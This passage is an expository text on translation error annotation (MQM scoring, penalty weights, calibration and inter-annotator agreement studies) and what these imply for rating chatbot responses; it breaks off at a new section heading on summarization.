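The MQM Council therefore published a calibrated version in 2024. The client decides how many penalty points per thousand words are tolerable and which score should count as a bare pass, and the formula stretches the scale to fit:

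calibrated score = 100 − points per thousand words × (100 − pass mark) / tolerable points per thousand words

In one of the 2024 paper's examples, the client tolerates 20 points per thousand words, which gives a raw score of 98, and wants that score to appear as 85. A translation with 15.6 points per thousand words has a raw score of 98.44 and a calibrated score of 100 − 15.6 × 15/20 = 88.3. Calibration makes the differences between translations easier to see without changing which ones pass.

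The choice of tolerance, on the other hand, can change whether a translation passes. The election text has 13.8 points per thousand words. The tutorial reports a calibrated score of about 96.5 with a pass mark of 90, which implies that the client's tolerance is 40 points. Elsewhere, Lommel and colleagues use a tolerance of 10 points, equal to ten minor errors or two major ones. At that tolerance, the same six errors give a score of 86.2, and the translation fails.

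The severity points are conventions too. The 2013 version of MQM adopted the values in LISA's model, 1, 5 and 10 for minor, major and critical errors, and MQM's developers said they had not yet determined whether these values were valid in general. A later version of the standard recommended 1, 10 and 100.

The 2024 paper describes how one large translation department chose error weights to fit its evaluators' judgments. The evaluators had previously marked errors and separately judged whether each translation was acceptable, but the two didn't match well. They had rejected some texts with two or three errors and accepted others with twenty. The department calculated how many errors, on average, separated acceptable from unacceptable translations, tried several sets of weights, and adopted the set that came closest to this threshold. It then asked evaluators whether the scores for new translations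 matched their own impressions. Developers could check a formula for chatbot responses in the same way, by comparing its scores with annotators' separate overall judgments.

Another drawback of adding up penalties is that, whatever the weights, enough trivial errors count as much as a critical one. If a critical error carries a 25-point penalty, 25 one-point errors lower the score just as much, and in a long text neither may change the average noticeably. Many organisations therefore fail any translation with even one critical error, regardless of its score. Scoring chatbot responses raises the same problem, since good style shouldn't make up for giving a fatal dose of a medicine.

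### How much text a score needs

Dividing by the number of words makes long and short texts comparable in theory, but scores for short texts are very unstable. One major error on a 250-word page amounts to 20 points per thousand words, which is enough to fail the page if the client tolerates 10.

Lommel and colleagues divide samples into three ranges by length. Below roughly 250 to 500 words (they give different limits in different places), they consider the uncertainty too great for an ordinary MQM score. They recommend statistical quality control, which factories use to decide from a few items whether to accept a whole batch. It estimates the risk of a wrong decision and doesn't produce a quality score. From about 500 to 5,000 words, the formulas above work reasonably well if the sample is close to the length for which the client set the tolerance, though the uncertainty is still considerable.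 The paper cites earlier work by some of the same researchers, who found that a stable score needs more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words.

The paper argues that readers become less tolerant of errors in texts above 5,000 words, because after noticing several they look out for more. A large buyer of translations told the researchers that one major mistranslation would fail a one-page sample, but that three or four, not seven, would fail a seven-page sample. The paper therefore proposes a curve on which the number of tolerable errors rises more and more slowly with length. The evidence for the curve's exact shape is thin, since it comes from asking quality managers how many errors they would accept at each length.

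Most chatbot responses are short enough to fall into the lowest range, but only part of the objection applies to them. Much of the uncertainty in a small sample comes from judging a long document by one page, and Lommel and colleagues make an exception for samples that cover the entire text. An annotator can read all of a 250-word response. The marks themselves are still uncertain, because two competent people may disagree about whether something is an error and how serious it is. For this reason, Lommel and colleagues reject scores for single sentences altogether.

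### The scheme researchers adopted

Machine translation researchers score single sentences, usually so they can average thousands of scores. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) designed the version of MQM that became the field's standard. They argued that anyone who scores or ranks translations is already reacting to errors, so it is better to record the errors. Other researchers can then calculate different scores from the same marks.

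Their annotators worked through whole documents in order, one segment at a time, where a segment is usually a sentence. They could go back and change earlier marks. A translation that looked doubtful alone but fitted the document was not an error, and one that would have been fine elsewhere but was wrong in this document was. Annotators chose from these categories:

| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
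| Accuracy | Addition, omission, mistranslation, untranslated text |
| Fluency | Punctuation, spelling, grammar, register, inconsistency, character encoding |
| Terminology | Inappropriate for context, inconsistent use |
| Style | Awkward |
| Locale convention | Format of addresses, currencies, dates, names, telephone numbers, times |
| Other | Anything else |
| Non-translation | The whole segment is too garbled to mark separate errors |

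There was also a label for errors in the source text, which didn't affect the score.

The researchers added a non-translation category after a pilot, because individual errors are meaningless in a segment garbled throughout. They dropped the critical level, which marks errors that are especially harmful for a particular use. News translations have no single use, so the researchers expected the line between major and critical errors to be highly subjective. Annotators could more easily distinguish major errors, which may confuse or mislead the reader, from minor ones, which a reader would notice without being misled.

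| Mark | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of its penalties, averaged over its annotators, so a lower score is better. This version doesn't divide by the number of words. The researchers told annotators to mark at most five errors per segment, choosing the most severe, so that long segments wouldn't collect huge penalties. The worst possible score is therefore 25, for five major errors or one non-translation.

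Minor punctuation errors carry such a small penalty because they don't change the meaning and software can easily correct them. The penalty mainly serves to separate systems that are otherwise equal. A punctuation error that does change the meaning, such as the missing comma in "Let's eat grandma", gets the full 5-point penalty.

Freitag and colleagues tried penalties from 1 to 10 for a major error, resampling their data at each value to see how stable the ranking of systems was. They chose 5 as the best compromise between keeping the ranking stable and telling systems apart. This makes 5 a sensible value for comparing systems, but it doesn't show that readers mind a major error five times as much as a minor one.

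The exact penalty for a major error hardly matters for averages over many segments. If we recalculate the study's results with major penalties at a fifth of their size, or at double, human translations still come first in both languages and the same systems still come last. But the penalty can decide which of two individual translations wins. Suppose one has a single major error and the other has three minor errors, at 1 point each. The second is better if a major error counts 5 points, but the first is better if it counts 2. Anyone turning marked errors into preference labels, or into a reward for one response, therefore has to justify the weights much more carefully than someone ranking systems.

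### A worked score

Take a new translation of the sentence about the bridge that remains closed until Friday:

> The bridge is remaining in a closed state until Thursday .

The example has the wrong day, a clumsy verb phrase and a stray space before the full stop. Three hypothetical annotators highlight the same three stretches of text but label them differently.

| Annotator | "Thursday" | "is remaining in a closed state" | Space before the full stop | Score |
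|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Major mistranslation: 5 | Minor awkward style: 1 | Minor punctuation: 0.1 | 6.1 |
| Ben | Minor mistranslation: 1 | Minor awkward style: 1 | Minor punctuation: 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Clara | Major mistranslation: 5 | Minor grammar: 1 | Minor punctuation: 0.1 | 6.1 |

Ben agrees with Anna about every category, but his score is about a third of hers because he thinks the wrong day wouldn't mislead anyone. Clara disagrees with Anna about one category but gives the same score. The segment's final score is the average of the three, 4.77.

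The choice of category can still affect the score in a few cases. If Clara had also labelled the stray space as grammar, it would have added 1 point to her score instead of 0.1. Calling the whole sentence a non-translation would have raised her score to 25. The score also depends on how annotators divide the text into errors. If Anna had marked "is remaining" and "in a closed state" as two awkward phrases, her score would have been 7.1.

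Apart from these cases, the category affects only the diagnosis. A developer would work on style after reading Anna's marks, and on grammar after reading Clara's. Users who need the category to affect the score can give error types different weights, as in *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), where a weight of 2 raises the penalty for two major errors of one type from 10 points to 20. But then two annotators who assign the same error to types with different weights will get different scores.

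In the error-detection task at WMT26 (2026), automatic systems must find errors and mark each as minor or major. They may also name a category, but this doesn't affect their result. The human annotations come from a form of Error Span Annotation, a simpler scheme without categories. The organisers convert the systems' marks into scores by starting at 100 and subtracting 10 points for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, so a major error is now worth four minor ones instead of five.

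### What professional translators found

Freitag and colleagues tested their scheme on 1,418 English-to-German segments and 2,000 Chinese-to-English segments from WMT's 2020 competition. They used ten translations of each segment. People wrote three of the German translations and two of the English ones, and machine translation systems produced the rest.

Six professional translators worked on each language pair, and three of them marked the errors in each segment. The researchers rotated the documents through all 20 possible groups of three. Each translator marked all ten versions of an assigned document in random order, without knowing which system had produced which. The study produced more than 100,000 annotated segments.

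Freitag and colleagues could compare the results with three other sets of ratings. WMT had published scores out of 100 from its own evaluators, who were researchers and translators for German and online crowd workers for Chinese. The crowd workers had compared each translation with a human one and never saw the Chinese. Freitag and colleagues collected the other two sets by having a new group of crowd workers and a group of professional translators rate the translations from 0 to 6, with the source text and the whole document in view. These translators hadn't taken part in the MQM marking.

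These are the rankings for English into German:

| Translation | WMT's own ranking | Crowd, 0–6 scale | Professionals, 0–6 scale | Professionals, MQM | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human-P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2.25 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2.33 |
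| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 2.35 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2.45 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.48 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.99 |

The most striking change was in the ranking of Human-P, which linguists produced by rewording an existing human translation as freely as they could. WMT's evaluators ranked it last, while the professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues think less expert raters prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. They add that annotators who have to highlight errors are less likely to penalise a translation merely for being free.

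Freitag and colleagues report a low correlation between WMT's ranking and MQM's for German, and a negative one for Chinese into English. For Chinese, WMT ranked the only human translation it rated last, while MQM ranked it above every machine system. The human translations account for much of the mismatch. Among the machine systems alone, WMT's official scores and MQM put 14 of 21 pairs in the same order for German, and 18 of 28 for Chinese. This agreement is better than chance but poor for two measurements of the same thing.

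Marking errors may not explain all of this, because WMT's evaluation also differed in who did the rating, what they could see, and how many ratings each segment received, which averaged less than one. The professionals who used the 0-to-6 scale are a much better comparison, and their ranking was almost the same as MQM's. Two neighbouring systems changed places in German, and two tied in Chinese. Hiring professionals therefore seems to have mattered far more for the ranking than asking them to mark errors. When crowd workers used this scale with the source text in view, even they came close in German, putting 41 of the 45 pairs of systems in the same order as MQM, but they matched only 27 in Chinese.

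The two professional methods did differ on individual segments, where their correlation was only about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues also cite the wider gaps between systems under MQM as evidence that it makes finer distinctions. The gaps alone are weak evidence, because a scale that runs to 25 will usually produce larger differences than one that runs to 6. MQM's clearer advantage is that its marks show what went wrong.

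Mistranslation was the main problem in both languages. The next table shows how unevenly the two largest categories contributed to the score. The first two columns of figures cover all the translations, and the last covers the machine systems.

| | Share of all marked errors | Share of these that were major | Share of the machines' penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, English into German | 42% | 24% | 62% |
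| Fluency, English into German | 34% | 2% | 13% |
| Accuracy, Chinese into English | 52% | 69% | 70% |
| Fluency, Chinese into English | 30% | 11% | 11% |

Ranking the systems only by accuracy errors, or only by major errors, gave almost the same order as the full MQM score. Freitag and colleagues conclude that accuracy still determined the quality of these 2020 systems. The annotators certainly judged errors of meaning to be more serious, but the formula also increased accuracy's influence on the score. In German, a fifth of all marks were for punctuation, but these contributed less than 2% of the machines' penalty points. The instructions also favoured accuracy slightly, because when one stretch of text contained several equally severe errors, annotators recorded only the category listed first, and accuracy was at the top of the list.

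The breakdown is still useful for diagnosis. For German, eTranslation lost fewer points per segment than Tohoku-AIP-NTT for fluency (0.25 versus 0.30) but more for accuracy (1.48 versus 1.19). Human translators did better than the machines in most categories but added more material that wasn't in the source. Freitag and colleagues suggest that people sometimes give up a little accuracy to make a sentence read well.

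Ranking systems reliably with MQM can take many ratings. The researchers simulated smaller studies to see how many ratings per system would reproduce the full ranking closely, with an expected rank correlation of 0.9. They needed 951 for German and 3,720 for Chinese, which is more than the 2,000 segments in the Chinese test set. Chinese probably needed more because its systems were much closer together. It helped to spread the ratings over many documents, with three consecutive segments from each, and to use the same segments for every system. The simulation treated the full set of MQM ratings as the truth, so these figures show only how many ratings give a stable ranking.

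The six translators also differed noticeably in how they scored. In German, their average scores ranged from 1.69 to 2.45, and in Chinese from 3.50 to 6.27. They marked different mixes of documents, which explains some of the variation, but the researchers had given each a similar amount of work from every system. The differences were larger within categories. For fluency, one translator of Chinese assigned 1.13 points per segment, more than three times another's 0.33.

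Similar totals can hide this. For example, two of the German annotators, raters 2 and 6, had almost the same average score, 1.79 and 1.76.

| Points per segment | Rater 2 | Rater 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 1.21 |
| Fluency | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Everything else | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Total | 1.79 | 1.76 |

Rater 2 often used the label for awkward style, and rater 6 hardly ever did. A developer who needed only the average score could treat the two raters as interchangeable, but accuracy made up 46% of the problem according to one and 69% according to the other.

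## Where annotators disagree about errors

Two annotators can give translations the same average score while marking them down for different qualities, as raters 2 and 6 did in the study by Freitag and colleagues. Explaining this requires looking separately at each decision an annotator makes. Someone who marks "Thursday" as a major mistranslation has decided that the sentence contains an error, which words the error covers, what kind of error it is and how serious it is. Researchers have measured agreement on each of these decisions.

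### Counting matches

Kappa needs a fixed list of items to label, but annotators who mark errors create their own list as they go. Researchers therefore often report an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × matching marks / (first annotator's marks + second annotator's marks)

F1 runs from 0, when no marks match, to 1, when all of them do. Suppose one annotator marks "stay" and "Thursday" in "The bridge stay closed until Thursday", and another marks only "until Thursday". If any overlap counts as a match, F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. If we count matching characters instead, the annotators marked 12 and 14 characters, with 8 in common, so F1 is 0.62. If the spans have to be identical, F1 is 0.

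F1 doesn't correct for chance. Two people who mark many errors in a long text will sometimes overlap by accident, so an F1 of 0.5 isn't equivalent to a kappa of 0.5.

### One sentence, three translators

In a 2014 study of annotator agreement, Lommel and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in 150 sentences for each of four language pairs (English to and from Spanish and German). Three to five translators worked on each pair, with written guidelines, a training session and a list of 20 error types. The researchers chose sentences that needed only one to three corrections because errors in worse sentences tend to overlap.

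A word-by-word comparison of the translators' labels gave kappas from 0.18 to 0.36 for pairs of translators, with an average of 0.30. WMT's ranking tasks for the same language pairs had averaged between 0.32 and 0.40, but the comparison is rough because those kappas measure agreement on choices between translations rather than on labels for words.

One of the Spanish translations shows where the disagreement came from. It begins by calling a first-year student "Un primer año estudiante de PPE", with the words in the wrong order. It then has "había sido" ("had been") where Spanish needs "había ido" ("had gone"). Finally, the student tells someone "Es hija de un cerdo fascista", where "Es" ("is") stands for "You're".

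All three translators marked the word order and the mistranslated verb. Translators 1 and 3 marked "primer año estudiante" and "sido", while translator 2 marked "primer año estudiante de PPE" and "había sido". Both word-order spans are defensible, because Spanish allows two corrected orders and "de PPE" moves in only one of them. Only translator 1 noticed the error in "Es".

| Translators | Words with the same label | Kappa | Agreement on which error types the sentence contains |
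|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 15 of 19 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 3 | 18 of 19 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 2 and 3 | 16 of 19 | 0.53 | 1.00 |

Translators 2 and 3 found exactly the same errors but have the lowest kappa. Translators 1 and 3 have the highest kappa even though they disagreed about whether a third error existed, because that error was a single short word. Part of the low average kappa in this study therefore reflects disagreements about where errors begin and end, which would hardly matter to a developer.

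The error in "Es" also fits several categories. It is a mistranslation if the right word is "Eres", the informal "you are". If the speaker is formal, the translation should be "Usted es", and leaving out "Usted" is an omission. Translator 1 called it an agreement error because the verb doesn't match the unspoken subject "you". The guidelines required translators to choose the first suitable type on the list unless a more specific one applied. By that rule, the error would be a mistranslation, but a translator who saw only a grammatical error might never have considered that category.

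The hierarchy of error types caused more confusion. Translators were supposed to use a general type when none of its subtypes fitted. For example, no grammar subtype covered the misused verb in "he slept the baby", so the right label was "grammar". Several translators wrote to ask which level to use. Lommel and colleagues suggest that translators who felt sure of the terms chose specific types, while others chose general ones to be safe. Translators may also have disagreed about whether a phrase was wrong at all, depending on their dialect or education.

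### Whether there is an error

In the Spanish-to-English part of the 2014 study, one translator marked 98 errors and another marked 255 in the same 150 sentences. Annotators can disagree far more about what to mark as an error than about how to categorize it, as Stymne and Ahrenberg found in *On the practice of error analysis for machine translation evaluation* (2012). They annotated English-to-Swedish machine translations themselves, using a scheme they had designed. In the second phase, they recorded 597 errors. They agreed on the category and position of 266, and disagreed about the category of only 44. Each of the other 287 was marked by only one of them. Some of these were the same error marked in two places, since a further 56 matched when they ignored position, but many were errors that one of them had missed or didn't accept.

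Longer texts make this first decision harder. At Apple, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared people with one another and with four language models on three collections of translations:

- WMT's 2023 data for English into German and Chinese into English, with three independent MQM annotations of each passage.
- Passages from web pages in 70 language pairs, with two MQM annotations of each.
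- WMT's 2025 data for 14 language pairs, with two annotations of each translation under Error Span Annotation (ESA), the scheme without categories, in which annotators choose the overall score themselves.

Annotators rarely agreed on which passages were free of errors, with an F1 of 0.10 on the 2023 data and 0.18 on the 70 language pairs. F1 was higher on the ESA data, at 0.47, but the texts were different. Many passages in the first two datasets were about 140 words long, and annotators often differ over whether a small flaw in a nearly perfect translation of that length counts as an error. Many chatbot responses are at least that long, so asking annotators whether a response has any flaw is unlikely to produce consistent answers.

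### Where it is

Annotators who notice the same error often mark different spans of text. In *LQM*, Magdy, Alwajih and colleagues (2026) had experts mark errors in translations between English and seven Arabic dialects. For 377 items with two annotators, agreement (F1) was 0.82 if overlapping spans counted as matches and 0.44 if the spans had to be identical.

Almaghout and colleagues found less agreement than the Arabic study did. Even when one shared character was enough for a match, F1 between annotators was 0.51 on the 2023 data, 0.45 on the ESA data and 0.36 on the 70 language pairs. The Arabic study used single sentences from television dialogue, which probably explains much of the difference, because a short sentence has fewer places where an annotator might see an error.

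Agreement on location also depends on the type of error. Popović (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, studied English user reviews translated into Croatian and Serbian. Two evaluators had highlighted whatever changed the meaning of the original, without assigning categories. Popović later identified the linguistic cause of each error, then used the F1 formula to measure the overlap between the words the two evaluators had marked.

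| Cause of the error | Overlap between two evaluators |
|---|---|
| Mistranslated word | 83.6% |
| Word left untranslated | 83.5% |
| Ambiguous word | 75.2% |
| Phrase that needed rewording | 68.4% |
| Negation | 63.4% |
| Word order | 60.4% |
| Omission | 34.7% |
| No identifiable cause | 19.7% |
| All marked words | 59.3% |

Evaluators can easily locate an error in a single word, but a mishandled negation may affect a whole sentence. An omission has no words to highlight, so some evaluators inserted one symbol for a missing phrase, others inserted one for every missing word, and one highlighted the correct words on either side of the gap. The last cause in the table, which covers personal style preferences and marks that extended past the actual error, accounts for about a quarter of all marked words.

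Lommel and colleagues found a similar problem with word order. For German into English, translators disagreed in 8.9% of comparisons about whether a sentence had a word-order error, and in 24.2% they agreed that it did but marked different words. With mistranslations, they disagreed more often about whether a sentence contained one (27.1%) than about where it was (4.4%).

### What kind it is

Stymne and Ahrenberg measured how much detail reduces agreement between annotators by comparing the same annotations at several levels of detail. They annotated 50 sentences, discussed the problem cases, wrote 23 guidelines and then annotated another 50. Each row of the table adds a requirement to those in the row above.

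| What both annotators had to agree on | Before the guidelines | With the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Basic type: missing, extra, wrong or misplaced word | 77% | 80% |
| Linguistic type, such as spelling or meaning | 68% | 74% |
| Grammatical form and similar details | 62% | 71% |
| Part of speech and other remaining details | 39% | 58% |
| Whether the error affects adequacy, fluency, both or neither | 32% | 45% |
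| Severity, on a four-step scale | – | 28% |
| Exact position | – | 25% |

The guidelines made little difference to agreement on the four basic types but raised it substantially on the detailed labels. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since the annotators were more experienced by the second phase. Agreement necessarily falls as annotators have to match on more details. With the guidelines, the largest drop, 17 percentage points, came when they also had to agree on severity. Adding the part of speech and other remaining details lowered agreement by 13 points, as did separating adequacy from fluency.

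The choice between adequacy and fluency resembles a deciding-dimension question. When the two annotators marked the same error, they disagreed about adequacy and fluency in 94 of 308 cases. In about three quarters of those 94, one annotator had answered "both" and the other had chosen a single quality. In fewer than a tenth, one had answered "adequacy" and the other "fluency". They could tell the two qualities apart fairly well, but had trouble deciding whether an error affected only one. A question that allows only one answer would force annotators to pick one quality in such cases, and they might pick differently.

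Almaghout and colleagues calculated F1 for individual categories, counting two marks as a match only if they overlapped and shared a category. The "best model" column gives the highest result of the four models.

| Category | Between people, 2023 data | Best model with people, 2023 data | Between people, 70 language pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Omission | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
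| Punctuation | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Addition | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Awkward style | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Grammar | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Spelling | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Date format | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Inconsistency | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Currency format | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Register | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

On the 2023 data, agreement is much lower for rare categories than for common ones. In the last column, however, people agreed better on dates and currencies, which were also rare, than on grammar or awkward style. A currency format either follows the local convention or it doesn't, whereas awkwardness is a matter of degree. Clear definitions may therefore matter more than frequency, though the figures for rare categories rest on few examples.

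These scores combine noticing an error, locating it and naming it, so a low score doesn't show which step failed. Popović's evaluators overlapped on 83.6% of the words in mistranslations, but they didn't have to label them as mistranslations. The texts and methods differ too much for a direct comparison with 0.37, but having to choose a label probably explains some of the gap. Lommel and colleagues found that translators often confused "mistranslation" with "terminology", tending to use "terminology" for single words and "mistranslation" for longer stretches.

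When Magdy and colleagues looked only at overlapping spans, annotators agreed quite well on the scheme's six broad categories, which range from the choice of dialect to faulty character encoding. Kappa was 0.681, just above Krippendorff's lower threshold. F1 was 0.66 for the broad categories and 0.48 for detailed types. The kappa leaves out every error that only one annotator noticed, so it measures agreement on the category, not on the annotation as a whole.

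### How serious it is

On the same overlapping spans, kappa for severity was only 0.427. Stymne and Ahrenberg, who had written no guidelines on severity, gave different severities to 120 of the 307 errors whose severities they could compare, but only 6.7% of these disagreements were by more than one step. A one-step disagreement can still matter, because under MQM's default penalties, which Magdy and colleagues also use, a major error carries five times the penalty of a minor one.

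Almaghout and colleagues conclude that minor errors are harder to agree on than major ones. People did agree less on minor errors in the ESA data and in the 2023 data, where F1 was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. On the 70 language pairs, however, their F1 was higher for minor errors (0.27) than for major ones (0.20). The models consistently did worse than people on minor errors.

Annotators' agreement on which translations are catastrophic varies widely by language. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025), Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues treated a translation as catastrophic if its ESA score was below 10 out of 100, then checked how well a second annotator's scores identified the same translations. F1 was 98% for Egyptian Arabic and 86% for Serbian, but 24% for Estonian and 13% for Russian. In the first two languages, many translations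 were in the wrong variety or script, which a native reader sees at once. Catastrophic translations were rarer and less obvious in Estonian and Russian.

All these differences affect the final scores. Almaghout and colleagues report that alpha for MQM scores was below 0.667 for both 2023 language pairs and for nearly all of the 70. Two people reached that threshold for translations into English from Russian and Chinese, and agreement was lowest for pairs that didn't include English. ESA scores were mostly below it too, so letting annotators choose the score did not solve the problem. Almaghout and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may be unrealistic for a task this difficult, but lowering it wouldn't make the score of any single passage less noisy.

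### Models as annotators

Developers increasingly use models to judge chatbot responses, so it matters whether the models' judgments match people's. For error spans, they mostly didn't in 2025. According to Almaghout and colleagues, the best automatic systems in WMT's 2025 task, all of which used language models, reached a character-level F1 of 9 to 13%, while a second human annotator reached 47%.

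Part of the difficulty is mechanical. When Almaghout and colleagues asked models to give the character positions of each error, at least 80% of the positions didn't match the words the model had quoted, so the researchers had to locate the errors by searching for the quoted words instead.

Newer models do much better. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) compared models with professional annotators on 225 test questions translated into nine languages. GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.55, while the older GPT-4o-mini reached 0.15 and LLaMA-4 0.13. GPT-5.2's score ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages. Each language had only one human annotator, so we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed with the first more than the model did.

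The Apple study also shows that high agreement does not necessarily mean high quality. For English into Egyptian Arabic, alpha between people was above 0.90 in every type of text, far higher than for almost any other language. About 60% of these translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead of Egyptian Arabic. People consistently followed the instruction to give such translations a score of 0. The four models received the same instruction but gave these translations high scores because the meaning was correct, and alpha between models and people was negative.

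The human figure is weak evidence of how well people weigh ordinary errors, because a clear rule reduced most of the task to recognising the variety, and scores that split into zeros and everything else produce a high alpha. But it shows how much an explicit rule can help when people can tell whether it applies. The models' failure is harder to detect without human annotators, since several models that all fail to account for the variety would agree with one another.

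In some cases the models agreed with people better than people agreed with each other, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did for 20 of the 32 language pairs without English. Almaghout and colleagues warn against concluding that the model could replace the annotators, because people agreed so little on these language pairs that their agreement was a poor standard for judging the model. They suggest using models to find faulty annotations instead. For English into Hindi and Thai, two sets of human annotations had almost no agreement or less than chance would give, and Gemini matched one set far better than the other. This suggests a problem with one set, but someone would have to reread the translations to confirm it, since the model and the annotators it matched better might have made the same mistake.

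### Choosing the categories

The results support using a small number of top-level categories, since annotators agreed best on Stymne and Ahrenberg's four basic types and on the six broad categories of the Arabic scheme. But a short list works only if it covers the errors that occur. *Data-driven Asian Adapted MQM Typology and Automation in Translation Quality Workflows* (Silva, Buchicchio and colleagues, 2024) compared three lists on customer-service chats translated into Japanese, Korean and two varieties of Chinese. The shortest had 15 error types, only two of them for mistranslation. When a mistranslation fitted neither, annotators had to pick something else, such as "unintelligible", and they often picked differently. The experiment was partly to blame, because the list's designers had intended annotators to be able to choose the general category "mistranslation", but the software didn't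 let them.

Annotators also need a rule for errors that fit several categories. Suppose a user asks for a child's dose of a medicine and a chatbot gives the adult dose. One annotator might call the response inaccurate, another might say it didn't follow the request, and a third might call it unsafe. All three are right, and unless the instructions give one category priority, their labels will differ even though they noticed the same error. Such a rule makes labels more consistent, but it also affects how many errors are counted in each category. If accuracy always comes first, annotators will record more accuracy errors and fewer failures to follow the request.

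After the 2014 study, Lommel and colleagues wrote a decision tree, which leads the annotator to a category through a series of questions. Their training materials had assumed too much knowledge of linguistics. The translators knew how to fix errors but weren't used to classifying them. Ordinary readers judging a chatbot are likely to have even more trouble with terms such as "coherence". The researchers also merged "typography" with "punctuation" because separating them provided little useful information. They split "function words", one of the most disputed categories, into several types to give developers more detail, which may well have made agreement harder. They wrote the paper before the next round of annotation, so it doesn't show whether the revisions helped.

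Annotators should rate an error's severity in a separate question from its category. They agree less on severity than on broad categories, and options such as "serious factual error" and "slight inaccuracy" would mix the two judgments. If two annotators chose different options, it would be unclear whether they disagreed about the kind of error or only about its severity.

Several researchers have also adapted the categories to their material. When Magdy and colleagues applied MQM to their Arabic translations, 60% of the 6,113 marked errors fell under "mistranslation". Their own scheme separated these into more informative types. The most common, with 904 errors, was the use of Modern Standard Arabic or its features in place of the dialect, which the models in the Apple study failed to detect. Errors in choosing the variety or level of formality made up between 40% and 82% of all errors in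 translations from English into the dialects, but almost none in the opposite direction, where wrong meanings were the main problem. A developer can act on these distinctions much more easily than on a long list of mistranslations. But the agreement figures cover only the new scheme, so they don't show that it is more reliable than MQM.

Silva and colleagues found a clearer mismatch between error categories and language. Their company's general error list had no category for particles, the short words that mark grammatical roles in Japanese and Korean, so annotators often labelled particle errors as wrong prepositions. An expert who reviewed the annotations judged that 35.6% had a problem with the error type, 23.8% with the severity and 13.2% with the span.

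The researchers wrote a new list that added error types for particles and for classifiers, the counting words that Chinese requires between a number and a noun. For one Chinese sentence with a missing classifier, one annotator using the general list had chosen "omitted determiner" and another had chosen "other part of speech omitted". With the new list, both chose "omitted classifier", but overall agreement hardly improved.

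| Average kappa | General list, 47 types | Short list, 15 types | Adapted list, 39 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.628 | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| Korean | 0.366 | 0.454 | 0.355 |
| Simplified Chinese | 0.464 | 0.352 | 0.520 |
| Traditional Chinese | 0.192 | 0.194 | 0.189 |

Only Simplified Chinese had its best result with the adapted list. The test was small, with two annotators for each language who already knew the general list. In Korean, one annotator found 713 errors with the adapted list and the other found 159. The new error types for particles and classifiers worked, but the annotators still disagreed about the four kinds of mistranslation.

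Adapted categories can therefore make labels more informative without making them more consistent overall. If each detailed type belongs to one broad category, developers can collect detailed labels and combine them whenever agreement is too low, as Stymne and Ahrenberg did, whose 80% and 25% figures come from the same annotations. This works when annotators disagree between "mistranslation" and "terminology", which both belonged to accuracy in the 2014 study. It doesn't help when they disagree about the broad category. A missing plural "-s" may be bad grammar, which belongs to fluency, or a sign that the system misunderstood the number, which belongs to accuracy.

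### Disagreement that instructions can't remove

Popović argues that some disagreement is legitimate. Evaluators compare a translation with the correct version they have in mind, and a negation or a long phrase may have several correct versions. Evaluators who agree that something is wrong can still mark different words because they would correct it differently. She advises researchers to reduce this disagreement where they can, but not to worry about what is unavoidable.

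A rule could settle other disagreements that look like matters of taste. In one review, the name of the game *Last Night on Earth* appeared in full and as the abbreviation LNOE. The system translated the full name but left the abbreviation in English. One evaluator preferred the English name and marked the translated one as an error, while the other preferred a translation and marked the abbreviation. An instruction on how to treat names would have settled this, and Popović recommends similar instructions for omissions and verb forms, along with a clear statement of the quality that evaluators should judge. In her data, alpha was 0.61 when evaluators looked for changes of meaning with the original in view, and 0.51 when they marked whatever was hard to understand without seeing the original. It was 0.20 in another dataset, whose evaluators had only been told to highlight errors, but only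 11 sentences in that dataset had several annotators.

Her argument is most convincing for disagreements about where an error begins and ends. It is less convincing when one translator finds 98 errors and another finds 255, since different ideas of the best repair can't explain why one saw nothing to repair where the other marked an error. It also doesn't solve the practical problem for people who use the labels. Stymne and Ahrenberg compared two Swedish systems whose patterns of error differed significantly according to one annotator but not the other.

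Stymne and Ahrenberg suggest recording the corrected version each annotator has in mind. If two annotators label an error differently but propose equally good corrections, both labels may be valid. If they propose the same correction, they probably saw the same problem and need a clearer rule for naming it. These cases can't be told apart from the category labels alone.

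## The four summarization ratings and how well annotators agree on them

Unlike a translation, a summary has to leave out most of its source. People who judge summaries therefore have to decide whether the writer chose the right content, as well as whether the text is accurate and well written. Summarization researchers commonly ask them to rate coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, each from 1 to 5.

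### Five questions about readability

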